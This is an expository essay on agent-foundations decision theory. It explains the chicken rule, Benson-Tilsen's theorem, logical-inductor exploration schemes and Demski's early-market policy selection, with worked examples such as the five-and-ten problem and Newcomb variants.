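Replacing W by T gives T ↔ □(T → T). Since T → T is provable, T is true, and the agent takes the ten. A theorem of provability logic guarantees a solution whenever the agent's choice depends on itself only through what is provable. The solution is unique up to provable equivalence, and a program can compute it, so we can work out what an agent with an imaginary oracle would do.

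In this example the system proves T. It therefore also proves that the agent does not take the five and, for every amount, that the five is worth that amount. The agent still chooses correctly, but the five has no definite value. *Third-person counterfactuals* attributes such gaps to the lack of an explicit chicken rule in modal updateless decision theory. With the explicit rule, the system cannot prove which bill the agent takes, and each bill has a single value.

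### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines an agent that knows the order of its own search and has no explicit chicken rule. The agent has finitely many actions and a halting oracle. For each action, it goes through the possible payouts in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payout. The theorem assumes that the payout depends only on which action the agent takes, and that each action's true payout is provable.

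For each action, the agent records either the true payout or the first payout on its list. If the system proves a false payout for an action, it also proves the true one, and together these imply that the agent does not take the action. Every payout for that action is then provable, so the agent records the first one on its list.

Suppose the first value the agent tries is 0 for the ten and 5 for the five. If the system proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would record those values and take the five. So if "the agent does not take the ten" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable, so the agent takes the five.

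Benson-Tilsen derives an exact condition for two actions. Leaving ties aside, the agent takes the worse action exactly if the first payout it tries for the better action is lower than both of these numbers:

- the true payout of the worse action
- the first payout it tries for the worse action.

With more actions, the agent takes the one that wins every such pairwise comparison, and there is always exactly one.

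The condition shows which search orders are safe. Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the bill on the left and 10 first for the bill on the right. If the ten is on the right, the agent takes it, because the first payout it tries for the ten is not lower than 5. If the ten is on the left, the agent takes the five, because the first payout it tries for the ten, 0, is lower than both 5 and 10. If the agent tries 10 first for both bills, it takes the ten in either arrangement. In general, the agent risks passing over the action for which it tries the lowest payout first. If at least two higher payouts are possible, there is a world in which this action pays the higher of them and another action pays the lower, and in that world the agent does not take the best action.

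If payouts have no upper limit, the agent is safe only when it starts every list with a symbol for infinity. If there is a highest payout, Benson-Tilsen concludes that the agent has to start with that payout for every action, although starting with the second highest can also be safe, depending on how the agent breaks ties. He regards this search order as a form of the chicken rule, because a proof that the agent will not take an action would give that action the highest possible score. When he writes that playing chicken is "the only way to win", he is comparing search orders for this kind of agent. The theorem does not cover agents that do not know their search order or cannot consult an oracle. Benson-Tilsen says that an agent could also succeed in these worlds by asking what the world would pay if a different program stood in its place. He sets this method aside because he wants to study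 agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves. He presents the theorem as "some small evidence" that logically omniscient agents may have to limit their self-knowledge.

### The situations in which the agent takes the other option

The rule ensures that each option has only one provable value, but that value can still be wrong. If the agent does not take a, a proof of "if A() = a then U() = u" may not show what utility it would have got by taking a.

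A system such as Peano arithmetic has many models, which are structures that satisfy all its axioms. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Non-standard models also contain elements larger than every ordinary number. Because a number can encode a proof, a non-standard element can count as a proof in its model even if no real proof exists. A statement is provable exactly if it is true in every model. The value of option a is therefore the payout the agent gets in every model where it takes a. If the agent does not really take a, all of those models are non-standard.

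In such a model, the agent takes a because the chicken rule takes effect. Otherwise, the agent would find the same values as it does in reality and make the same choice. The model therefore contains a "proof" that the agent does not take a. So the agent judges each untaken option by situations in which it provably does not take that option.

This makes no difference if the payout depends only on which bill the agent takes, but it matters in the following problem. Taking the five always pays 5. Taking the ten pays 10 unless S has a proof that the agent leaves the ten, in which case it pays 0. A sound system cannot prove that an agent leaves the ten if the agent actually takes it, so any agent that takes the ten gets 10, including a simple program that takes it without reasoning.

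An agent with the chicken rule still takes the five. Let C be the statement "if the agent takes the ten, then S proves that it does not".

1. Suppose S proves C.
2. By the definition of the payouts, S then proves that taking the ten pays 0. It also proves that taking the five pays 5.
3. Suppose S has no proof that the agent leaves the ten. The chicken rule then does not make the agent take the ten, and 0 is the only provable value for it.
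4. The agent takes the five, either because it compares 0 with 5 or because the chicken rule makes it take the five.
5. So the agent takes the ten only if S proves that it does not. This is C.
6. S can carry out this argument, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". By Löb's theorem, it proves C.

The agent therefore finds a value of 0 for the ten and takes the five. This resembles the case of the hardware fault, where the ten got a value of −90. In both cases the agent considers only an abnormal way of taking the ten, and attributes the losses caused by the abnormality to the ten itself.

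The problem is arguably contrived, since it penalises the agent for what a formal system proves about it, and the derivation works only if the payout refers to the same system that the agent uses. An agent with a stronger system avoids this derivation, but one can write a matching problem for that system. The example is still a concern because the agent gets no warning that anything is wrong. If the payout depended on whether S is consistent, the agent would find no values and stop with an error. Here it finds exactly one value for each bill, as it does when nothing is wrong. Benson-Tilsen's theorem does not apply, because the ten pays 10 but S cannot prove that it does.

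### Applying the rule to whole policies

The rule applies to policies if A() returns a complete policy instead of a single action. The agent first checks, for each policy π, whether S proves "A() ≠ π", and adopts π at once if so. Otherwise, it looks for a proof of each policy's average payout. In the example with the lamp and the two bills, it finds the correct payout of all four policies, including the three for which the evidential selector got 0 ÷ 0, and adopts "always ten".

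The rule requires a separate check for every policy, so two actions and twenty possible observations require 1,048,576 checks. Checking each action on each observation would take only 40 checks, but it would not be enough. S might prove that the agent leaves the ten on at least one of the two colours, without proving this for red or for green individually. Every check on a single action would then pass, although S could still prove any value for "always ten". Without an oracle, each check is also a long search for a proof.

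A more serious problem is that the agent commits itself to adopting any policy, however terrible, that S proves it will not adopt. This is safe only if S is sound, and consistency is not enough. Slepnev's post originally said that the rule could take effect only if S were inconsistent, but he changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. For example, if S consists of Peano arithmetic and the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, then S is consistent but proves that every statement has a proof.

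- S therefore proves that the chicken rule takes effect for the first policy on the list, so that the agent adopts the first policy.
- It follows that S also proves that the agent does not adopt the second policy.
- Because S is consistent, it does not prove that the agent rejects the first policy.
- The agent checks the first policy and finds no such proof. It then checks the second, finds a proof and adopts the second policy, whatever that policy is.

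Commenters on Slepnev's post worked through the case of two options. If S is inconsistent, the agent adopts the first policy on its list. A designer could guard against both failures by putting two harmless policies at the top, but other false axioms can lead to any policy. Suppose a designer adds the axiom "this agent never gives all its money away" as a reassurance. The agent can now prove that it will not adopt the policy of giving all its money away, so it adopts that policy. An agent that acts in the real world also needs empirical beliefs, and some of these will be false.

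The agent also cannot use accurate information about its own choice. If someone adds to S a prediction of its policy that would otherwise have been correct, the rule makes the agent choose a different policy, and the prediction becomes false. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He adds that it is unclear whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule.

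### When being predictable pays

The rule also limits what others can prove about the agent. If S cannot prove which policy the agent will adopt, neither can another agent that reasons in S or in a weaker system. An observer with a stronger system can still work out the choice if that system proves that S is sound.

Nesov points out that the chicken rule prevents a proof of "I cooperate" but can leave "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates" provable, and the agent needs only this conditional statement in the prisoner's dilemma. A comment on the post *Predictable Exploration* describes the rule as cutting all the logical links it can between the agent and whatever predicts it. Cutting them helps in matching pennies, where one player wins by guessing the other's move, but does harm when a partner needs a short proof that the agent will cooperate.

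The "agent simulates predictor" variant of Newcomb's problem shows how hard it is for an agent to be predictable in a way that benefits it. The predictor has much less computing power than the agent, so the agent can simulate it and learn what it has predicted. Taking both boxes then looks better whatever the prediction was. The predictor can foresee this even with its limited computing power, so it leaves the closed box empty.

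Nesov suggested extending the chicken rule to the predictor. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and fills the closed box only if it succeeds. The agent spends a small number of steps looking for a proof that the predictor will succeed, and takes both boxes if it finds one. This should keep the agent from knowing the prediction too early, and might make its behaviour simple enough for the predictor to analyse. Nesov left proving that this works as an open problem. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Nesov replied that he was not proposing a complete decision procedure.

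Alternatively, the agent could stop thinking early and take one box while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* explains that this is difficult for an agent that relies on proofs, because it would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have verified that the predictor makes no false predictions. The commenter thinks the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length makes it very unlikely that any length of proof search meets both conditions.

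The chicken rule is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to immediately take any option with probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this might give the options only an infinitesimal probability, above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Random exploration, in which the agent takes each option with a small fixed probability, keeps the probabilities at ordinary positive values.

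## Exploring single actions at random

An agent that uses probabilities can avoid giving any option probability zero by taking every option now and then, which lets it estimate each option's value from real trials. This only works if the agent cannot tell in advance when a trial will happen, so it has to be uncertain about the output of a program it can read. Ordinary probability theory does not allow that uncertainty, but logical inductors do.

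### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The paper presents the algorithm as a market in which each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the algorithm's current probability for the statement, so if the share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" costs 10 cents, the probability is 10%. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another.

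Traders are programs that buy and sell each day based on the prices. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows only polynomially with the number of the day, and a logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such process of proving theorems.

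This one condition forces the prices to become accurate. Suppose a simple program outputs a new true statement every day, each with a very long proof. If shares in these statements kept selling for 80 cents, a trader could buy one a day and gain 20 cents whenever a proof arrived. Its profits would grow without limit, so the prices must approach $1, often long before the proofs appear. No efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits of π, so the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

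The market also prices statements about the agent that uses it. "This program outputs 'take the ten'" is a mathematical statement, and the agent can be unsure whether it is true until the agent has finished computing. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. It doesn't make decisions either, so a designer has to add a rule that turns prices into actions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) adds that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about "counterpossibilities", such as what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give. An agent needs these beliefs to value an option it won't take.

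### A trader that never loses

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows that these beliefs can stay wrong forever. The agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. Utility is a tenth of the dollar amount, so the five is worth 0.5 and the ten is worth 1. Each day the agent uses that day's prices to compare the expected utilities given each action:

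```
A():
    if E(U | A() = 5) > E(U | A() = 10): return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

Traders influence these conditional values through conditional bets. A bet on B given C is cancelled if C is false. A trader can build one from ordinary shares by buying one share in "B and C" and selling q shares in C. This costs nothing to enter if q = P(B and C) ÷ P(C). If C is then false, all the shares are worthless and nobody wins or loses. The bet's fair price is therefore q, the conditional probability given by the ratio formula.

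Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets so heavily that the expected utility given the five stays near 0.5 and the expected utility given the ten stays near 0.

1. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the five.
2. The five brings 0.5. The trader's bets on the five were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
3. The agent did not take the ten, so the trader's bets on the ten are void.
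4. The trader still has its money and does the same thing the next day.

Other traders may bet that the ten is worth 1, but they are too poor to move the price. Their bets are void as well, so they never earn the profits that would give them more influence. The market still counts as a logical inductor because nobody can make unlimited money from its mistake. (If the result of a round takes more than a day to arrive, the trader can use the same trick on a subset of the rounds.)

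The example proves only that some logical inductors lead the agent to take the five every time. One commenter on the post asked whether such a rich trader was representative of the real difficulty. Another answered that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. The first commenter also suggested adding traders who bet that the agent will take each action with probability at least ε, a small positive number. This would keep the conditional values defined, but it would not make the rich trader lose money, because that requires the agent to actually take the ten sometimes, even if the market already expects it to.

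A different objection is that the agent could prove what each bill pays. If the market's prices had to be consistent with everything already proved, the agent would take the ten. The reply was that the two bills only illustrate harder problems in which the agent cannot prove the payoffs in time and has to generalise from experience.

### Doing what seems too unlikely

Garrabrant considers adding an exploration clause to the agent:

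```
A():
    if P(A() = 5) < ε:  return 5
    if P(A() = 10) < ε: return 10
    if E(U | A() = 5) > E(U | A() = 10): return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The first two lines are the chicken rule with "improbable" in place of "provably false". An agent with a sound proof system never has to take an action because of the chicken rule, but this agent sometimes does take the improbable action, which is called epsilon-exploration.

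The program contains no source of randomness. It makes its actions unpredictable by acting against its own predictions, a technique that Garrabrant explains in the talk *What Would I Do?* (2020) with a simpler program. The simpler program goes left if the probability it assigns to going left is below p, and otherwise goes right. This probability is the market price of "left". If the price kept falling clearly below p, the program would go left on those days and a trader could profit by buying. If the price kept rising clearly above p, the program would go right and a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore approach p, and the program behaves like a biased coin.

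Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below p. They illustrate it with a friend who has a brain scanner and asks how likely it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, the listener will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim is false if the listener is confident that it is true, and true if the listener is confident that it is false, so the listener's probability ends up so close to 80% that the listener cannot tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%. In the market, this result requires traders' orders to change continuously with the prices. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, a sentence with p = 0.5 would have no price that balances the market.

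Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the rich trader again keeps the expected utility given the ten near 0. The agent prefers the five, but it takes the ten whenever the probability of doing so drops below 0.01, which happens in roughly 10 of every 1,000 rounds. Each time, the agent receives a utility of 1, and the trader loses almost $1 on every bet it made at a price near 0. These rounds keep occurring, so the trader eventually runs out of money. Traders who bet on the correct value gain at its expense, and the expected utility given the ten approaches 1. From then on the agent takes the ten, except when the probability of taking the five drops below 0.01.

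The rounds in which the agent takes the five have a "lower density" of at most ε. This means that the share of fives so far keeps returning to ε or below, or arbitrarily close to it, but need not settle there. In a comment on the talk, Garrabrant explains this for the program with p = 0.5. It might go left many times in a row, but the share of lefts comes arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often. The same is true on any subset of rounds that is easy to compute.

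### Why the agent must not see a trial coming

If the agent took its less favoured bill on a fixed timetable, say every hundredth round, the market would soon learn the timetable. On all the other rounds, the probability of taking the ten would return to 0, and the rich trader could restrict its bets to those rounds. The agent could take the ten thousands of times, learn that it pays 10 on every hundredth round, and still take the five on the other ninety-nine. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that knows it is not about to explore can treat that as a different case and fail to apply what it learned from exploring. They recommend a rule like the one in the program above, under which the agent does something else if it is too sure which action it will take.

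An agent can learn from more than its own past. The program for day n is one in a sequence, and most of its evidence comes from earlier, simpler programs. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* (2018) argues that exploration can therefore help even with a choice an agent faces only once, because a very large agent can simulate slightly smaller ones facing the same choice. Each agent has a small chance of exploring disastrously, but few of them will. The post's author replied that the standard design still explores infinitely often, so learning from other agents does not make it explore less.

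A small ε also makes the conditional values less reliable. *Musings on Exploration* points out that any error in an estimate of P(B and C) grows when the agent divides by P(C). An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 if C has probability 0.5, but 0.1 if C has probability 0.01.

### Disasters and falling rates

An agent that explores at random keeps taking bad actions. If an action loses $1,000,000 and the agent takes it with probability 0.001, exploration costs $1,000 per round on average. An agent that earns $10 a round by taking the right bill would be far better off never exploring.

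Averages understate the problem when a loss is permanent. If an agent takes a fatal action with an independent probability of 0.001 per round, its chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about 0.005%. *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits as actions that no agent should try out.

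The post also predicts that an agent able to edit itself would remove its exploration steps. A commenter disagrees, because the agent might recognise that it needs those steps to reason about the alternatives. The post's preferred safeguard is for the agent to hand the choice to a human when it suspects an irreversible trap. This works only if the agent can suspect the trap before trying the action.

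Exploring less and less often reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, sets two conditions. The rate must fall to zero, so that the agent's behaviour approaches the best available, but the total amount of exploration must be infinite, so that a trader who misprices a good action loses without limit. A rate of 1/2ⁿ on round n falls too fast. The rates sum to 1, so the expected number of trials is only 1, and a rich trader can survive them. A rate of 1/n seems to meet both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. The expected number of trials is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million.

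But a trader can choose to misprice the ten only on rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates on those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. In a comment on *What Would I Do?*, Garrabrant explains how traders could prevent exploration on such a sparse set of rounds altogether. One trader holds down the value of the good action, while another keeps the price of "the agent takes this action" just above the exploration threshold. The second trader buys shares in a false statement, but at such low prices that its total loss is limited. With a fixed ε of 0.01, it would lose a cent per share on every round and eventually go bankrupt.

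*Density Zero Exploration* fixes this by making the agent explore enough on every set of rounds that an efficient trader could pick out. It gives each efficiently computable infinite set X of rounds a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the kth round in X, the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.01, then on the twentieth of them, round 1,048,576, the agent explores with probability at least 0.0005, compared with about one in a million under the 1/n rule. The sum 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without bound, so no trader can misprice the ten on that set forever. The overall exploration rate on round n is the sum of the contributions from all the sets that contain n, and it still falls to zero.

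*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) found a gap in the natural proof that the trials never stop. According to that proof, if the trials did stop, a trader could get rich by selling overpriced shares in "the agent explores today". But if the trader has to wait a long time to learn whether the agent explored, its possible debts may grow without limit while it waits. If it waits for each result before selling more, it trades so rarely that its total profit is limited, because prices keep falling between trades. The author later added that the problem disappears if results arrive quickly enough on some subset of the rounds, and marked the post as deprecated.

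A falling exploration rate does not protect against permanent disasters. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that an agent must never take an action that destroys all value forever, and that this contradicts the requirement of infinite exploration.

### Borrowing from bandit methods

Statisticians have long studied bandit problems, in which a learner divides its effort between trying options and using the best one found so far, and *Musings on Exploration* describes some of their methods. One is to add a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried options, since trying an overrated option corrects the estimate. If an agent values the five at 5 and the ten at −90, it will try the ten only if the bonus for the ten is more than 95. A bonus that grows for as long as an option stays untried will eventually outweigh any gap, but it will also lead the agent to try the action that loses 1,000,000.

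Another approach adds to each option's expected reward an estimate of how much the agent could gain later from what it learns by trying that option. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the ten is worth 10 and a 99% chance that it is worth −90. If the ten is worth 10, taking it brings 5 more per round than taking the five. With 1,000 rounds left, the expected gain from one trial is therefore 0.01 × 5 × 1,000 = 50. The expected loss is 0.99 × 95, or about 94, so the agent takes the five. With 10,000 rounds left, the expected gain is 500, so the agent tries the ten.

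*Musings on Exploration* favours exploration that the agent expects to be worthwhile, since such an agent also has a reason to avoid suspected traps. But the usual logical-inductor setting scores every round separately, so it cannot represent lasting losses or the later benefits of a trial. The method also doesn't help an agent that gives the favourable hypothesis probability 0, because its expected gain from exploring is then 0 however many rounds remain.

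In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. With the same 1% chance as before, it would try the ten after about 100 rounds on average. *Musings on Exploration* describes it as the only strategy on its list without a separate exploration mechanism that an environment could single out and punish, as in the Troll Bridge problem. A commenter objected that Thompson sampling still randomises, and the author agreed that a suitably altered environment could punish it too.

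### What an unpredictable trial leaves out

Exploration can teach the agent the wrong thing even when it does no harm and the agent gives up nothing to explore. Garrabrant changes the payoff so that the agent receives the value of the bill it takes plus 100p, where p is the market's probability that it takes the five. (He also rescales the total, which doesn't affect the choice.) If the agent always takes the five and p is 1, it gets 5 + 100 = 105. If it always takes the ten and p is 0, it gets 10 + 0 = 10.

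| Predicted probability of the five (p) | Payoff if it takes the five | Payoff if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

The agent can look up p before it acts, so it compares the payoffs within a single row, where the ten is always worth 5 more than the five. Suppose it starts by taking the five almost every time. Its rare trials of the ten bring 109 instead of 104, so it learns to take the ten more often. The market lowers p in response, and the agent moves down the table until it earns about 11 per round, even though every value it has learned is correct. The trials cannot raise or lower p, because the exploration clause works only if the market cannot predict them.

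This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor knows as much as the agent. The standard version has the same result. Suppose the closed box holds 10 with probability q, the market's probability that the agent takes one box, and the open box holds 1. Taking one box has an expected value of 10q and taking both has 10q + 1, so the agent learns to take both, even though reliably taking one box would yield 10 and reliably taking both yields about 1. The usual evidential argument for taking one box fails here because the agent already knows q, so its choice gives it no further evidence about what the closed box holds. If the predictor instead knows the agent's actual choice, taking one box yields 10 and taking both yields 1, so the agent takes one box.

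A perfect predictor can still cause problems if the agent sees what is in the box before choosing. Suppose the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent would do so each time it saw a full box, and would become nearly certain of doing so. But the exploration clause makes it take both boxes once it is nearly certain of taking only one. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so the agent sees only finitely many full boxes.

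Garrabrant expects a similar failure in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If both start out cooperating, the agent's random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so defecting gives the agent a higher payoff. The agent learns to defect more often, and the opponent learns to predict this and defects too, but the agent sees no link between its own defections and the opponent's.

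Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 for value-based reinforcement learners, which learn a value for each action from the rewards it brings. In Newcomblike problems, such a learner cannot converge to a policy unless the policy is "ratifiable", meaning that it only chooses actions that are optimal for an agent following that policy. "Always five" is not ratifiable in Garrabrant's example, because an agent that everyone expects to take the five would get 110 by taking the ten and only 105 by taking the five.

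Demski and Garrabrant describe an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone else explores too. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals as a random experiment, this may turn out well, because the interviewer could not have predicted the theft or might not think a one-off anomaly deserves punishment. An agent that routinely steals would not get the job. Exploration therefore leads the agent to assign stealing a high value that is accurate only for agents that rarely steal.

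In the example with the two bills, an evidential policy selector with the right numbers would compare 105 for adopting "always five" with 10 for adopting "always ten" and choose correctly. Random trials of single actions instead measure the result of departing briefly from a policy that everyone still expects the agent to follow. To learn the value of taking the ten reliably, the agent would have to explore in a way that others can predict. But *Predictable Exploration* points out that the agent's own market could then also predict the exploration, and the values of the other actions might again be undefined or wrong. This difficulty led to proposals for exploring whole policies.

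## Exploring and selecting whole policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give an example of how unannounced trials can mislead. A driverless car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which. The careful days bring fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys, so the trial favours careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows that they are careful, other drivers cut them off and refuse to give way, which makes journeys much longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial didn't measure this effect because other drivers didn't know when the car would be careful.

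### Trials that others can foresee

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considers using an easily predicted pseudorandom source to run the trials. Everyone would then expect the action on a trial round, and the payoff would include the effect of their response to it.

But the agent's own market could also predict the trials, which again makes the values of actions it rules out unreliable. Predictable trials also cause problems in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who predictably cooperates gives the other a reason to defect. The agent's trials of cooperation would go badly, and it would learn to defect.

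Demski's answer to the problem with games is to explore policies instead of actions. One policy, which he calls NicerBot, estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If NicerBot adds 0.01, an opponent who cooperates with probability q expects

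1 − q + 2 × (q + 0.01) = 1.02 + q.

The opponent therefore gains by cooperating more, up to q = 0.99. At that point NicerBot always cooperates, the opponent gets 2.01 and NicerBot gets 1.98. Beyond 0.99, NicerBot can't cooperate any more often, so further cooperation only lowers the opponent's payoff. If the agent occasionally adopted NicerBot and the other player could see this, the agent could get nearly 2 in those trials instead of the 1 from mutual defection. It would then learn to use NicerBot on ordinary rounds too.

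Demski acknowledges problems with this story. The exploring agents that compare single actions would defect against NicerBot, because they treat its probability of cooperating as fixed, in which case defecting always yields 1 more. A shrewder opponent might deliberately defect until the agent learned to offer a more generous policy. Demski sets these problems aside and turns to the agent's ability to predict its own trials.

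### An early market that chooses and a late one that informs

His solution is to let a less informed version of the agent choose the policy. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives the design in full. On round n, the agent runs its logical inductor for a short time f(n), such as log n, and uses those early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full time n and gives the late prices to the policy, which returns an action:

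```
A(n):
    early = market prices after f(n) steps
    if exploring: policy = a random policy from the list
    otherwise:    policy = the one with the highest expected
                           utility according to early
    late = market prices after n steps
    return policy(late)
```

The late market's prices serve as the observation. A policy here is a program that takes any prices the late market might produce and outputs an action. If f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, then on round 1,048,576 the early market has run for only 20 steps and the late market for 1,048,576.

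The agent decides when to explore by acting against the early market's predictions, as in the exploration clause for single actions. The early market, which compares the policies, cannot predict a trial because the trial depends on the price that this market is still settling. Anyone with more time can run the early market to the end, read off the price, and work out whether the agent is exploring and which policy it has picked. The agent's late market can also predict the trial, but this does no harm because the late market no longer has to compare policies.

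The early market is too small to reason about round n specifically. Writing down n takes about log n digits, and after only about log n steps the market is not yet trading most statements of that length. Demski therefore has it value each policy on an unspecified round x whose early market runs for the same number of steps. If that number is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, every round from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151 has a 20-step early market. The early market picks a policy that does well across all of these rounds, and the policy reads the details of the actual round from the late market. Demski also assumes traders with exponential computing time instead of the usual polynomial time.

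In the problems Demski looks at, the useful policies are simple programs that rely on the late market for most of the reasoning, though a policy could in principle ignore the market and do all its own reasoning. One such policy takes the action with the highest expected utility. Another, NicerBot, needs only the probability that the other player cooperates and a source of randomness.

### Why the list must grow slowly

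The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, most of the value estimates at any time will be very inaccurate, even though each policy's estimate eventually becomes accurate. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate then favours policies whose estimates are too high. For example, if a thousand policies are all worth 5 and the estimates are wrong by up to 1 in either direction, the highest estimate will probably be close to 6.

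Demski relies on traders to correct this. Suppose the chosen policy's estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. A trader may not know which policy will be chosen, but it can bet against every policy whose estimate is within 0.1 of the highest. The bets against policies that aren't chosen are void, and the bet against the chosen policy earns at least 0.4 on average. No trader can keep profiting like this forever against a logical inductor, so the overestimate has to shrink. The list of policies can't grow too fast, because the trader needs time to find the ones near the top. Demski does not work out the rate, but thinks it quite likely that a suitable one exists.

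As before, only overestimates correct themselves in this way. An undervalued policy has to wait for a random trial.

### What an early choice gains

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent converges to taking the ten, because its trials eventually give it correct values for both policies. In Garrabrant's example, if the payoff depends on the late market's prediction, the agent can also learn that being known to take the five is worth 105, because the late market predicts every trial.

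The design was mainly a response to Agent Simulates Predictor, the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute the prediction. Demski gives the agent n steps and the predictor fewer, g(n). The predictor runs its own inductor for g(n) steps and fills the closed box if it is, say, at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. An agent that chooses at time n already knows the prediction, so it takes both boxes, and the predictor learns to leave the closed box empty.

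Now let f(n) be much smaller than g(n). If n is a million, the agent might choose its policy after 20 steps and the predictor might run for 1,000.

1. The early market does not yet know what the predictor will conclude. It has learned from earlier rounds that the predictor is usually right about the agent's policy.
2. The policy "take one box" therefore has a value of about 1,000,000, and "take both" about 1,000.
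3. The agent adopts "take one box".
4. The predictor has enough time to repeat the early market's calculation. It sees which policy the agent has adopted and fills the box.
5. The late market can compute that the box is full, but the policy tells the agent to take one box anyway.

With a cutoff of 95%, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box with a probability just above 95%, which yields almost 1,000,050. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the best policy is to take one box every time.

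The order f(n) < g(n) < n is essential because if the agent chose its policy after the predictor had finished, it could already know the prediction, and the predictor could not respond to its choice. Agents that search for proofs seem unable to use the same method. But a comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains that a logical inductor can learn to trust a predictor that uses stronger logic without checking each proof, so there is quite likely a period when its choice is both sensible and early enough.

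An early choice also protects the agent from a form of blackmail. A predictor sends a letter demanding 1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster is going to happen, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance and costs 1,000,000. An evidential agent that decides after reading the letter pays, because, given the letter, paying proves that there is no disaster and refusing proves that there is. But an agent with the policy of paying gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, so it pays 990 on average and its risk of disaster is still 1%. The early market compares the two policies before any letter arrives and chooses to refuse.

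### How early is early enough?

Demski calls the design a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing f. The early market must have run long enough to form sensible beliefs, but not long enough to incorporate the facts that would spoil its choice.

Counterfactual mugging shows the trade-off in choosing how fast f grows. A predictor looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for 100. If the digit is even, it pays the agent 10,000, provided that the agent would have paid 100 in the other case. A market that cannot compute the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. A market that has computed that the digit is odd values the same policy at −100. With a slower-growing f, the early market has computed fewer digits, but the agent also takes longer to settle on reasonable policies.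 Demski thinks this is a real trade-off. An agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to compute has to take stranger possibilities seriously.

Sometimes no f is small enough. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It will choose to plant them only if the early market's prices leave its existence uncertain. If the agent's starting information includes axioms about itself or data from its senses, those prices can reflect that it exists from the start.

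In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo suggested running the market for an even shorter time first, to decide how to use the early market. Martín Soto replied that each added layer protects the agent from learning too much, but leaves the first decision to a market with less information. Soto sees no general solution, because deciding too early means having too little information and deciding too late means having too much. A designer has to know which kinds of problem the agent will face. Demski would prefer a method that follows human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore.

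The dependence on f also affects what the values mean. Demski argues that conditioning an early market on the agent's choice can largely recover the outside view, in which the payout is a function of that choice, because early prices still leave the choice uncertain. But a market that has run for 20 steps gives a different function from one that has run for 1,000, and he finds no basis for treating either function as the correct one.

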